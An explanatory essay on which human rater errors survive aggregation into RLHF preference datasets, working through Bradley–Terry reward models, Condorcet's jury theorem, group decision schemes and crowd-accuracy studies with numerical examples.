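# Which Human Judgment Errors Survive Aggregation into Preference Datasets

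## How human comparisons become a preference dataset

A preference dataset contains prompts, paired answers, and a record of which answer a person preferred. Developers of large language models use these datasets in the later stages of training to teach a model that can already continue text to behave well as an assistant. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the recorded choices into a numerical score for answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. RLHF is most useful when no program can check the quality being judged, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story is engaging.

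The people who make the comparisons are called raters, or in many papers annotators or labelers. Raters misread, get tired, have quirks, and sometimes trust a confident tone more than they should. Developers pool their judgments by averaging, by majority vote, or by fitting one model to all of them. Pooling removes some of these errors but leaves others unchanged, and a majority vote can enlarge the ones that remain. Following a single choice from the rater's screen to the finished model helps show which errors are removed, kept or enlarged.

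### From the screen to the stored label

Suppose a user asks what temperature water boils at on the summit of Everest. One answer reads, "I think it is around 70 °C, but I'm not certain." The other reads, "Water boils at 100 °C at any altitude." The first is correct, because thin air lowers the boiling point. A rater sees the two answers side by side and picks one.

Raters often also say how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary choice before training, which removes most of that detail. The standard form, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a row containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer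 was only judged better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The people who compare the answers vary a good deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Paid comparison work continues, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers the company engages through data work platforms. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human feedback platforms over eleven months, though many of their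 exchanges were open conversations or attempts to provoke bad behavior rather than comparisons.

Specialists now do part of the work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who advertise that rate to attorneys. Ordinary users also rate answers when a chatbot shows them two to choose from or a thumbs-up button, and Anthropic states that its training data may include user feedback. AI developers have not disclosed how much of the feedback behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

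Most pairs get one label or a few. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, to save money. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open NVIDIA dataset with over 40,000 samples, required three to five raters per pair and drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. They kept the three scores that agreed best, averaged and rounded them, and left ties out of reward-model training. Image preference datasets can use more raters. In *HPSv3* (2025), between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the main set. A pair with one label has no votes to combine, so in a dataset like InstructGPT's, judgments are pooled almost entirely across different pairs, when one model is fit to all of them.

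When several raters see the same pair, they often disagree. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 sampled pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Agreement is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because raters who make the same mistake also agree. Filtering also raises agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute their high agreement partly to discarding outlying scores and heavily disputed samples.

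### From labels to scores

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between that number and the clicks is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two answers. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

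The same statement is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability to the probability of its opposite. The log-odds of preferring A equal *r*(A) − *r*(B).

If 75 of every 100 well-informed raters prefer the hesitant, correct answer in the Everest pair, the odds in its favor are three to one. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the correct answer should score 1.10 higher. The scores could be 2.10 and 1.00, or 0.55 and −0.55, because the probability depends only on the gap between them. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward score as an absolute measure of value.

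Training amounts to logistic regression on score differences. It adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means raising the score of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Because the same network scores every answer, a recorded preference for "Water boils at 100 °C at any altitude" raises that answer's score and also, slightly, the scores of answers with similar content or tone.

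Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out raters with 69.6%. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to the whole team, which would include any mistake the whole team made.

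The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater or the interface. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model assumes that there are no rater effects and that a single number can capture a preference, but practice often violates these assumptions. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, likewise points out that this number has to combine helpfulness, tone and length with the effects of the rater's culture, the interface and the framing of the comparison.

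In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model's scores replace human comparisons at this step. If a confident tone earns a higher score, the language model learns to sound more confident, whether or not its answer about the boiling point of water on Everest is correct. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, but Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that they depend on human judgments in much the same way.

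### Three raters who make the same choice

Now let three raters, Dina, Marek and Joan, compare the Everest answers. All three click on the confident, wrong one.

Random error is variation in one rater's judgments with no consistent direction. Dina knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but at the end of a long session she misreads the screen and picks the wrong answer. Tomorrow she would probably choose the other one. We can measure this error directly by asking the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If every choice were an independent draw with the same odds, people who pick their usual side 80% of the time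 would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is very small, and judging how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user is largely a matter of taste. Still, if raters contradict themselves in nearly a third of cases, we can learn only a limited amount from any single label.

Marek dislikes computer programs that say "I", so he marks down every answer that uses the word, including the hesitant one, which begins with "I think". This is an idiosyncratic bias, a consistent leaning that other raters do not share. Asking Marek again would not expose it, since he would give the same reply. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in which each rater may be consistent but they are answering different questions, because one takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and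 another actionable.

Joan doesn't know the temperature at which water boils on Everest, and she takes the answer's firm tone as a sign of knowledge. If most raters in her position do the same, this is a shared bias, meaning that most raters lean in the same direction. It is also content-linked, because it depends on a property of the answer itself. A habit of picking whichever answer appears on the left would also be shared, but it wouldn't be content-linked, because it depends only on the answer's position on the screen.

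The dataset now holds three identical rows, which don't show that Dina's choice came from fatigue, Marek's from a personal dislike and Joan's from misplaced trust. A second session with Dina would reveal her slip, and comparing Marek's choice with other raters' choices would reveal his dislike. Neither method would reveal Joan's error, because the other raters tend to make the same mistake. Only a check against the facts would reveal it.

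Real raters are less tidy than Dina, Marek and Joan. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from two existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some close verdicts will flip by chance in a smaller pool. But if the removed raters had differed from the rest only by random error, the averages should have stayed roughly the same, so these raters seem to differ systematically from the rest as well as being inconsistent.

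### What it means for an error to survive

An error survives pooling if it shifts the expected score difference between two answers in favor of one kind of answer, no matter how many labels are added. The expected difference is the average over all the labels that might have been collected, so a shift caused by a few unlucky labels does not count. The shift must favor one kind of answer to exclude random error, which also has a lasting but less harmful effect.

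In the earlier example, 75% of informed raters prefer the correct answer, which gives a gap of 1.10. If one click in five is in effect a coin toss, the share choosing the correct answer falls to 70% (0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50%) and the gap falls to 0.85. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise but does not restore the gap to 1.10. The correct answer is still ahead, because random clicks shrink every pair's gap towards zero without changing its sign. Smaller gaps are harder to detect, so the developer needs more labels to see which answer is ahead.

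Suppose instead that no rater tosses a coin, but a confident tone adds 1.50 to the log-odds of whichever answer has it. If the wrong answer has it, the gap becomes 1.10 − 1.50 = −0.40, and only 40% of raters choose the correct answer. That share might come out as 35% or 45% in a hundred labels, but in a million it will be very close to 40%, and the wrong ranking will look certain.

A bias can survive aggregation without reversing the preference. With a pull of 0.50, the correct answer would still lead by 0.60, and this one pair would not show whether the smaller gap came from bias or from a large share of random choices. When the correct answer is the confident one, however, the same pull widens the gap from 1.10 to 1.60, while random choices still shrink it.

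Marek's dislike of "I" is harder to classify because its effect depends on who supplies the additional labels. It persists in full if Marek supplies another thousand, but is diluted if they come from people with unrelated quirks. In a team of 40, one rater who labels many comparisons can noticeably affect the dataset.

### An error by what standard

Dina, Marek and Joan were clearly wrong, because water on Everest does boil near 70 °C. Truth is the clearest standard of error, but many comparisons, such as one between two poems about a goldfish, have no correct answer.

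Another possible standard is the rater's own considered view: what she would choose with enough time, attention and information. Dina and Joan made errors by this standard too, since each would change her choice once rested or informed. Marek might well stand by his dislike after thinking it over. If so, his click reflects an unusual taste rather than an error.

The task's instructions set another standard, which can conflict with the others. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility (openness about uncertainty). All three clicks on the Everest pair would break that rule. Yet they suspect that the rule did damage, because raters came to favor answers that hedge and the reward model learned this preference. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. A rater who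 followed the instruction made no error by the task's standard, but may still have contributed to a shared bias as measured against the truth.

The standard that applies depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case any departure from what the designers would have said is an error. InstructGPT fits this description because its makers tested applicants partly on how often they agreed with the researchers. Raters may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 study by Bai and colleagues here, since the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Finally, raters may have authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, in which case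 their disagreement with the designers or with one another is not a sign of error.

Raters may also not have a considered view. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. But they argue that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often form a preference on the spot or answer without having one. Similarly, respondents in a classic 1964 study of public opinion gave nearly random replies when asked the same political questions months apart. A developer can still check such a label against the facts or the instructions, but the label can't misreport the rater's underlying preference, because there is none.

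## When pooling cancels errors and when it enlarges them

When a comparison has a right answer, or at least a standard for judging the raters' answers, we can calculate how much pooling reduces the raters' error. The calculation is simplest when raters give numerical scores and the developer averages them. Votes need separate treatment because a majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual raters are.

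### The error of an average

Suppose that *n* raters score the same answer on a 100-point scale. Each rater's error is the sum of a shared bias *b*, equal for everyone, and an individual error that averages zero across raters and has a standard deviation of σ. The average of *n* copies of *b* is still *b*, so averaging leaves the shared bias at full size. The individual errors partly offset one another, and how far they do so depends on ρ, the correlation between the individual errors of any two raters. The variance of their sum contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*². Adding the square of the shared bias gives the mean squared error of the average, which is the expected square of its distance from the right score:

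$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If raters share a bias of 4 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, a single rater's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is √116, or about 10.8 points. Averaging 100 raters whose individual errors are independent reduces the typical error to √17, or 4.1 points. The remaining error is almost all shared bias, so adding a million more raters would only reduce it to 4.0.

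If the individual errors correlate at 0.2, the typical error of the same 100 raters rises to √36.8, or 6.1. Adding more raters cannot bring it below 6.0, because the second term of the formula levels off at ρσ² instead of shrinking to zero. An average of *n* correlated raters is as precise as an average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which comes to 4.8 for 100 raters and never exceeds 1/ρ, or five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

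Correlated error and shared bias can be told apart only over many items, because on any single item the raters err together in both cases. If several raters rely on the same outdated web page, they err together on the question it covers, but on the next question they may rely on a different source and err in a different direction. Such errors tend to cancel out over thousands of items, but a shared bias towards confident answers persists because it favors the same kind of answer every time.

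Individual error also has two components, idiosyncratic bias (a rater's stable quirks) and random error. Adding raters reduces both, but collecting more scores from the same rater reduces only random error. Suppose that idiosyncratic bias contributes 36 of the 100 points of variance and random error the other 64, and that a developer has a budget for 100 scores. One hundred raters who each give one score reach the typical error of 4.1. Ten raters who each give ten scores reach 4.5, and one rater who gives all 100 reaches 7.3.

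According to Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, averaging several people's estimates cancels idiosyncratic bias as well as random error, while averaging two guesses from one person usually helps less. How much it helps depends on how the person makes the second guess. If the right answer is 50 and the first guess was 45, averaging helps only if the second guess is between 45 and 65. In nine experiments with 8,465 participants, Gaertig and Simmons asked some people to say whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. On most questions this reduced the benefit of averaging, and sometimes reversed it, because people's second guesses tended to be more extreme than their first, in the same direction. Repeated labels from one rater therefore cancel random error only to the extent that she judges afresh each time.

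### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

An average keeps a shared bias at its original size. A majority vote can do worse. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the basic result in 1785, for a group that chooses between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter is right with the same probability *p* and that the votes are independent. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

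$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h}\, p^h (1-p)^{n-h}$$

Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, state both halves of the theorem. If *p*, the probability that each voter is correct, is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of voters added and approaches 1. If *p* is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards 0. If *p* is exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

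The Everest pair from the previous section can illustrate how pooling both cancels and enlarges errors. When 75% of raters choose the correct answer, a majority vote of 11 raters is right 97% of the time. When a confident tone cuts that share to 40%, each rater is wrong 60% of the time, but a majority vote is wrong 65% of the time with three raters, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. The share of wrong votes stays near 60%, but the majority label records only whether that share is above half, which becomes more likely as raters are added.

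Owen and colleagues proved that when raters differ in skill, the accuracy of a large group's majority depends only on the raters' average probability of being right, provided that average is not exactly one half. Small groups can depart from this rule. If two raters are right 72% of the time and a third is always wrong, their average accuracy is 48%, but their majority is right 52% of the time because the two better raters win whenever they are both right. Conversely, if one rater is always right and two are right 28% of the time, their average accuracy is 52%, but their majority is right only 48% of the time. Such reversals can happen in datasets with three to five labels per pair, so an average accuracy slightly above one half does not guarantee that the majority will usually be right.

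In *Propagation of individual bias through group judgment*, Bottom, Ladha and Miller (2002) report two laboratory experiments on weighing uncertain evidence. Majority rule combined people's information well on some problems but failed to reduce their bias on the most difficult ones.

### Why separate votes still err together

Raters who never meet and vote in secret can still violate Condorcet's assumption of independence, because their votes can correlate even when they don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this to common causes, such as shared evidence, a shared language and shared working conditions. Evidence that misled one voter has probably misled others. For raters, the common cause is often the pair of answers being compared, because everyone who judges the pair reads the same text.

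One remedy is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances, within which votes may well be independent. But the theorem also assumes that people are right more often than not. Even if that holds over all questions, it rarely holds under every set of circumstances, because some circumstances mislead people. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

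Suppose a dataset has two kinds of pairs. On 80% of them, each rater is right with probability 0.75. On the other 20%, the wrong answer sounds more confident, and each rater is right with probability 0.4. The binomial formula then gives the following accuracy for the majority label.

| Raters per pair | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a misleading tone | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | 68% |
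| 3 | 84% | 35% | 75% |
| 11 | 97% | 25% | 82% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rises at first because the gain on ordinary pairs outweighs the loss on misleading ones. It falls between 11 and 101 raters because accuracy on ordinary pairs has little room left to improve, while accuracy on misleading pairs keeps falling. With one rater per pair, mistakes occur on both kinds of pairs, but with 101, practically all of them come from raters preferring the confident tone, and a second panel of 101 raters would almost always repeat them.

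### The effect of the pooling rule

In *Bias in Judgment*, Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) examined whether groups or individuals are more biased. They found fewer than 30 experiments that compared the two directly, covering 15 biases, seven of which had only one study each. Groups enlarged the bias more often than they reduced it, but neither pattern dominated. Kerr and colleagues therefore used a mathematical model to calculate how different ways of reaching a decision would affect the same individual judgments.

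They sorted biases by how a researcher would detect them. A "sin of imprecision" is a departure from a theoretical standard, as when 60% of people choose one of two equally good options. A "sin of commission" is using information that should make no difference, which a researcher detects by comparing judgments made with and without it. A position effect is a sin of commission, since moving an answer on the screen does not change its quality. A "sin of omission" is neglecting information that should matter, such as altitude in a question about the boiling point of water.

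The model links individuals to groups through a decision scheme, a table that gives the probability of each group decision for every possible split among the members. Kerr and colleagues compared four general types. If a group splits six to five, the larger side wins with probability 1 under simple majority, 0.55 under proportionality and 0.50 under equiprobability. Asymmetric schemes favor one option however few members support it, usually because its supporters can make a case that others accept as decisive. The table below applies these schemes to 11-person groups in which each member errs with probability 0.6. It uses the extreme form of the asymmetric scheme, in which the favored option wins if even one member supports it.

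| Decision scheme | How the group decides | Groups that err |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Each side's chance equals its share of the members | 60% |
| Simple majority | The larger side wins | 75% |
| Equiprobability | Every option with a supporter has an equal chance | 50% |
| Asymmetric, for the right answer | One member who has it convinces the rest | 0.4% |
| Asymmetric, for the wrong answer | One member who has it convinces the rest | Over 99.9% |

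The same individual errors can thus produce almost any group error, depending on the scheme. Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment that comes close to the case in the last row. Tindale, Sheffey and Filkins (1990) gave four-person groups problems that invite the conjunction error, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Even when three of the four members had avoided the error on their own, only 42% of the groups avoided it after discussion, evidently because the argument for the wrong answer was more persuasive.

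### The effect of the unbiased standard

Whether pooling reduces a bias also depends on how unbiased raters would judge. If the two options are equally good, unbiased raters should split evenly. Any lean is then an error, and majority rule enlarges it unless all raters already agree. If one option is correct, majority rule is more accurate than a single rater when raters are mostly right and less accurate when they are mostly wrong, as in Condorcet's theorem.

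The pattern is less regular when the standard falls between these cases. Suppose three quarters of the public prefer one of two poems about a goldfish, and the developer wants the labels to reflect this 75/25 split. Majority votes among 11 raters give the following results.

| Raters who choose the favored poem | Majorities that choose it | Bias before pooling | Bias after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
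| 40% | 25% | 35 points | 50 points |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 92% | 5 points | 17 points |
| 75% | 97% | 0 points | 22 points |

At 60%, the vote happens to exaggerate the lean by just enough to offset the bias. Kerr and colleagues found that majority rule reduces bias when between 50% and about 67% of individuals choose the favored option, and enlarges it outside that range. By the binomial formula, the upper limit is nearer 65%. In the bottom row, the vote creates a bias even though the raters have none, enlarging the true gap between the poems from 1.10 to 3.34 in log-odds. A developer who stores only the winner of each vote therefore overstates how strongly people prefer it, even if every rater answers honestly. The same exaggeration would be useful for a question with one correct answer.

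Majority voting enlarges a small shared bias when raters are almost evenly split and shrinks it when most of them agree. Suppose that 55% of raters choose an answer when it appears on the left and 45% when it appears on the right. If each label is the majority vote of 11 raters, the answer wins 63% of the time on the left and 37% on the right, so the 10-point effect grows to about 27 points. If the answer is plainly weak, so that 15% of raters choose it on the left and 5% on the right, it rarely wins a majority in either position, and the effect shrinks to 0.3 points.

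Kerr and colleagues used this result to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Kaplan and Miller (1978), in which an obnoxious lawyer influenced mock jurors before they deliberated but not afterwards. Kaplan and Miller thought the discussion had removed the lawyer's effect by directing attention to the evidence. But the evidence in their trials was either strong or weak, which put opinion near one end of the scale, where a majority rule would have removed the effect even without discussion.

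### From groups that talk to votes that a program counts

Kerr and colleagues studied groups that meet and discuss. Only part of their analysis applies when raters label answers separately and a program counts the labels, because the raters can't persuade one another. The results for simple majority still apply in full, since they follow from the arithmetic of counting. The proportionality results also apply when a developer collects one label per pair, because Kerr and colleagues note that proportionality would describe a group that adopts the view of one randomly chosen member. In a dataset like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons have a single label, a shared bias therefore affects each stored label as strongly as it affects individual raters. A vote among several raters would have reduced the bias on some pairs and enlarged it on others.

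Equiprobability and the asymmetric schemes describe how people give way or win an argument, so they do not apply to raters who don't discuss their judgments. If only one rater knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, that rater cannot correct the other ten. The lack of discussion also prevents a rater from misleading the others with a persuasive fallacy.

Pooling separate votes is least effective against sins of omission, in which raters ignore a relevant fact. Their votes, and any count of them, are the same whether the fact is present or not. Discussion can sometimes help. Kerr and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright, Lüüs and Christie (1990) in which individuals explaining a person's behavior ignored how many other people had behaved the same way, while groups took it into account. People who only read a transcript of another group's discussion, or a set of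 arguments that individuals had written, also began to use the information. Raters might likewise benefit from reading arguments before they vote, although those who read the same arguments would then share one more cause of error.

### A crowd tested on a thousand questions

These calculations don't show how often real crowds lean toward the wrong answer. For *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected about 510,000 responses from 1,707 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The 1,000 questions came from 50 domains, including celebrities' ages, dog breeds, product prices and election outcomes. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each of four conditions. The researchers took the median as the crowd's answer to numerical questions and the most popular option as its answer to multiple-choice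 questions.

When nobody saw other people's answers, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of its own members on a numerical question and at the 60th on a multiple-choice one. Ties lower the second figure. If 70 of 100 people choose the right option and the crowd does too, it ranks only around the 65th percentile. Over 20 questions on one topic, the crowd ranked at the 86th and 87th percentiles. It was seldom the best on any question, but individuals who did well on one often did badly on the next. The crowd's advantage was smaller in domains such as national populations, where some people were consistently better than the rest.

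The crowd's absolute accuracy is more relevant to preference labels. It chose the correct option on 72% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, and missed the other 28% despite having more than 100 votes on a typical question. Chance can explain some near-ties, but on most of the missed questions people probably leaned towards a wrong option. Such a lean can be very strong. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that thousands of fantasy-football players picked the favorite in over 90% of games, although underdogs were equally likely to win once the betting handicap was included.

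Simoiu and colleagues also tested what happens when people see earlier answers. Showing the three most recent answers, or the three from the most confident participants, made no significant difference to the crowd's rank. Showing the running consensus lowered the crowd's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd's rank fell from the 66th to the 63rd percentile, but its average relative error was slightly smaller than without social information (0.19 against 0.22), so the evidence of harm is clearer for choices than for estimates. The first three participants on each question saw no earlier answers. If they started badly, crowds that saw the running consensus did not recover, while the other crowds did. Displaying the consensus raises ρ in the error formula and can turn the random errors of three people into an error that the whole crowd shares.

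### When a shared error can be undone

A shared bias can be removed if its size and direction are known, but not by adding more people. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) asked 812 people to each estimate the number of objects in one of five jars, which held between 54 and 27,852 objects. The closest guess for each jar won a prize. Most people guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high, so the estimates had a long upper tail and their logarithms roughly followed a bell curve.

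Because of this shape, pooling the guesses by their median tended to give an estimate that was too low, since the median follows the typical person, while pooling by the mean tended to give one that was too high, since the tail pulls the mean up. For a jar of 659 objects, the curves that Kao and colleagues fitted predict a median of about 560 and a mean of about 735. For the largest jar, they predict a median of about 14,500 and a mean of about 35,500.

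The fitted curves also show how soon adding more people stops helping. On a logarithmic scale, the jar of 659 has a shared bias of −0.16 and a spread of 0.74. By the formula for independent raters, averaging about 20 people shrinks their individual errors to the size of the shared bias. With more people, the bias is the larger error. The largest jar has a bias of −0.65 and a spread of 1.34, so the two errors are about equal with only four or five people.

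Kao and colleagues found that the bias changed in a regular way with the number of objects. The average logarithm of the guesses was close to 0.87 times the logarithm of the true number, plus 0.68. To correct the crowd's median, they subtracted 0.68 from its logarithm and divided by 0.87, which gives the logarithm of the corrected estimate. They also built a corrected mean and a maximum-likelihood estimate, which finds the true number most likely to have produced the whole set of guesses. In simulations, each of the three beat each of five standard methods, including the plain mean and median, in 58% to 78% of trials. The advantage was weaker in samples drawn from the actual guesses. The corrected mean then beat only three of the five, and the new methods needed about 200 guesses for calibration before they outperformed the standard ones.

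The best method also changed once people influenced one another. Kao and colleagues measured how 602 participants revised their guesses after seeing what they believed was an average of other people's, and used the results to simulate ten rounds of influence. The maximum-likelihood estimate, generally the most accurate for independent guesses, became much less accurate when there were many objects, while the corrected mean remained accurate. A correction fitted to independent judgments may therefore fail once people have adjusted their judgments to one another's.

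All of these corrections were possible only because the researchers knew how many objects each jar held and the guesses, though too low, rose steadily with the true number. To correct raters' bias towards confident answers in the same way, a developer would need response pairs that resemble the rest of the dataset and have known right answers. Developers can get such pairs from factual questions, but not from comparisons between two poems, which have no known right answer.

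## What a fitted reward model keeps of each kind of error

When most pairs have a single label, as in InstructGPT's dataset, errors can cancel only across pairs. Whether an error cancels then depends mainly on whether it correlates with some property of the answers. If it does, the reward model can learn the error as if it were part of the answers' quality.

### Pooling across pairs that share features

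Statisticians first used the Bradley–Terry model for competitors who meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a current example, a chatbot arena in which 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. That is over 26,000 per model, enough to estimate a separate score for each. But in reward modeling, a given answer is typically compared with only one other answer, once. *N* answers then yield *N*/2 comparisons, while estimating *N* separate scores takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. When two answers are compared only once, the estimated gap between their scores is not finite, because widening it always makes the recorded choice more probable.

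Reward models get around this by computing each score from features, numbers that represent the answer's content and style. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs of answers, each pair on a different question and judged by one rater. In each pair, one answer is confident, the other is hesitant, and they are otherwise equally good. If the confident answers win 5,987 times, the fitted weight on confidence is ln(5,987/4,013), or 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.02. All 10,000 choices contribute to this weight, even though each pair was judged only once. Most real reward models learn their features along with the weights, and no feature is labeled "confidence", but they pool choices in much the same way.

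Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted like this can recover the score gaps behind raters' choices, given enough data and a reward that varies smoothly with the features. These gaps may differ from the gaps in quality. To show that the network also ranks answers correctly by quality, they assume that at any given difference in quality, raters pick the better answer at least half the time. This can hold on average even if raters usually pick the worse answer in every pair where it sounds more confident.

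Pooling through features has two further weaknesses. A large network can memorize individual labels, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorize erroneous ones. A tired rater's mistake may therefore persist in the model's score for the answer she misjudged instead of averaging out. The paper also notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so random error probably shrinks the gaps more on those prompts than on others.

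A model with too few features has the opposite problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that treats preference learning as a kind of voting, describes a proof that a weighted sum of fixed features can reverse even a unanimous preference, because the same weights apply to every comparison. As a simple example, suppose a model scores answers on length alone, and every rater ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer third. The best-fitting weight on length is positive, so the model ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every rater prefers the 100-word one.

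### A position effect in randomized order

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, so raters unaffected by position would choose it 62.2% of the time. Suppose also that appearing on the left adds an illustrative 0.8 to an answer's log-odds. A's log-odds are then 1.3 on the left, where 78.6% of raters choose it, and −0.3 on the right, where 42.6% do. If the software assigns sides at random, A's expected share is the average of the two percentages, 60.6%, and the fitted difference is about 0.43.

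The two log-odds average to exactly 0.5, but the fitted difference is smaller because the model pools choices, and the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens towards its ends. A stronger push shrinks the difference further. With a push of 3, for example, only 0.09 remains. But no push can reverse the order. Write *d* for the true difference, *b* for the push and σ for the Bradley–Terry curve, 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*). Because σ(*d* − *b*) = 1 − σ(*b* − *d*), the share that chooses A is

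$$\frac{\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma(b+d) - \sigma(b-d)}{2}$$

The curve always rises, so when *d* is positive, σ(*b* + *d*) exceeds σ(*b* − *d*) and the share stays above one half.

This argument holds only if each kind of answer appears on the left equally often. Suppose a developer compares a new language model with an old one, and the software usually puts the old model's answers on the left. If the new model's answers are better, the same push of 0.8 gives these results.

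| Comparisons with the better answer on the left | Raters who choose it | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.6% | 1.30 |
| 50% | 60.6% | 0.43 |
| 30% | 53.4% | 0.13 |
| 10% | 46.2% | −0.15 |
| 0% | 42.6% | −0.30 |

The order reverses once the better answer is on the left in fewer than about 21% of comparisons. The reward model has no input for the side of the screen, but it does receive the text, and two language models usually write somewhat differently. If the old model tends to open with a heading, the fit attributes part of the effect of screen position to headings. The reward model then gives higher scores to answers that open with a heading, even when no rater will ever see those answers side by side.

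### A bonus for confidence

Now suppose raters are drawn to a feature of the answer itself, such as a confident tone. A confident answer is worse than a hesitant one by 0.3 in log-odds, so unbiased raters would choose it 42.6% of the time. Its tone adds 0.4, which raises the log-odds to +0.1, and 52.5% of raters choose the worse answer. Randomizing which side each answer appears on does not help, because the tone moves with the answer.

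As with the Everest pair, more labels make the wrong result more certain. Over many comparable pairs, the worse kind of answer comes out ahead about 69% of the time with 101 labels and 94% with 1,001. The choices show only the sum of the quality difference and the bonus, so raters who truly valued a confident tone at 0.4 would produce the same data.

The bonus distorts the score gap in every pair whose answers differ in tone, but it reverses the order only when the confident answer is worse by less than 0.4. If the confident answer's true advantage varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the bonus reverses about 16% of the pairs that differ in tone, compared with about 29% if the standard deviation is 0.5. A developer who compares many answers of similar quality, as when one language model writes both, may therefore record more reversals.

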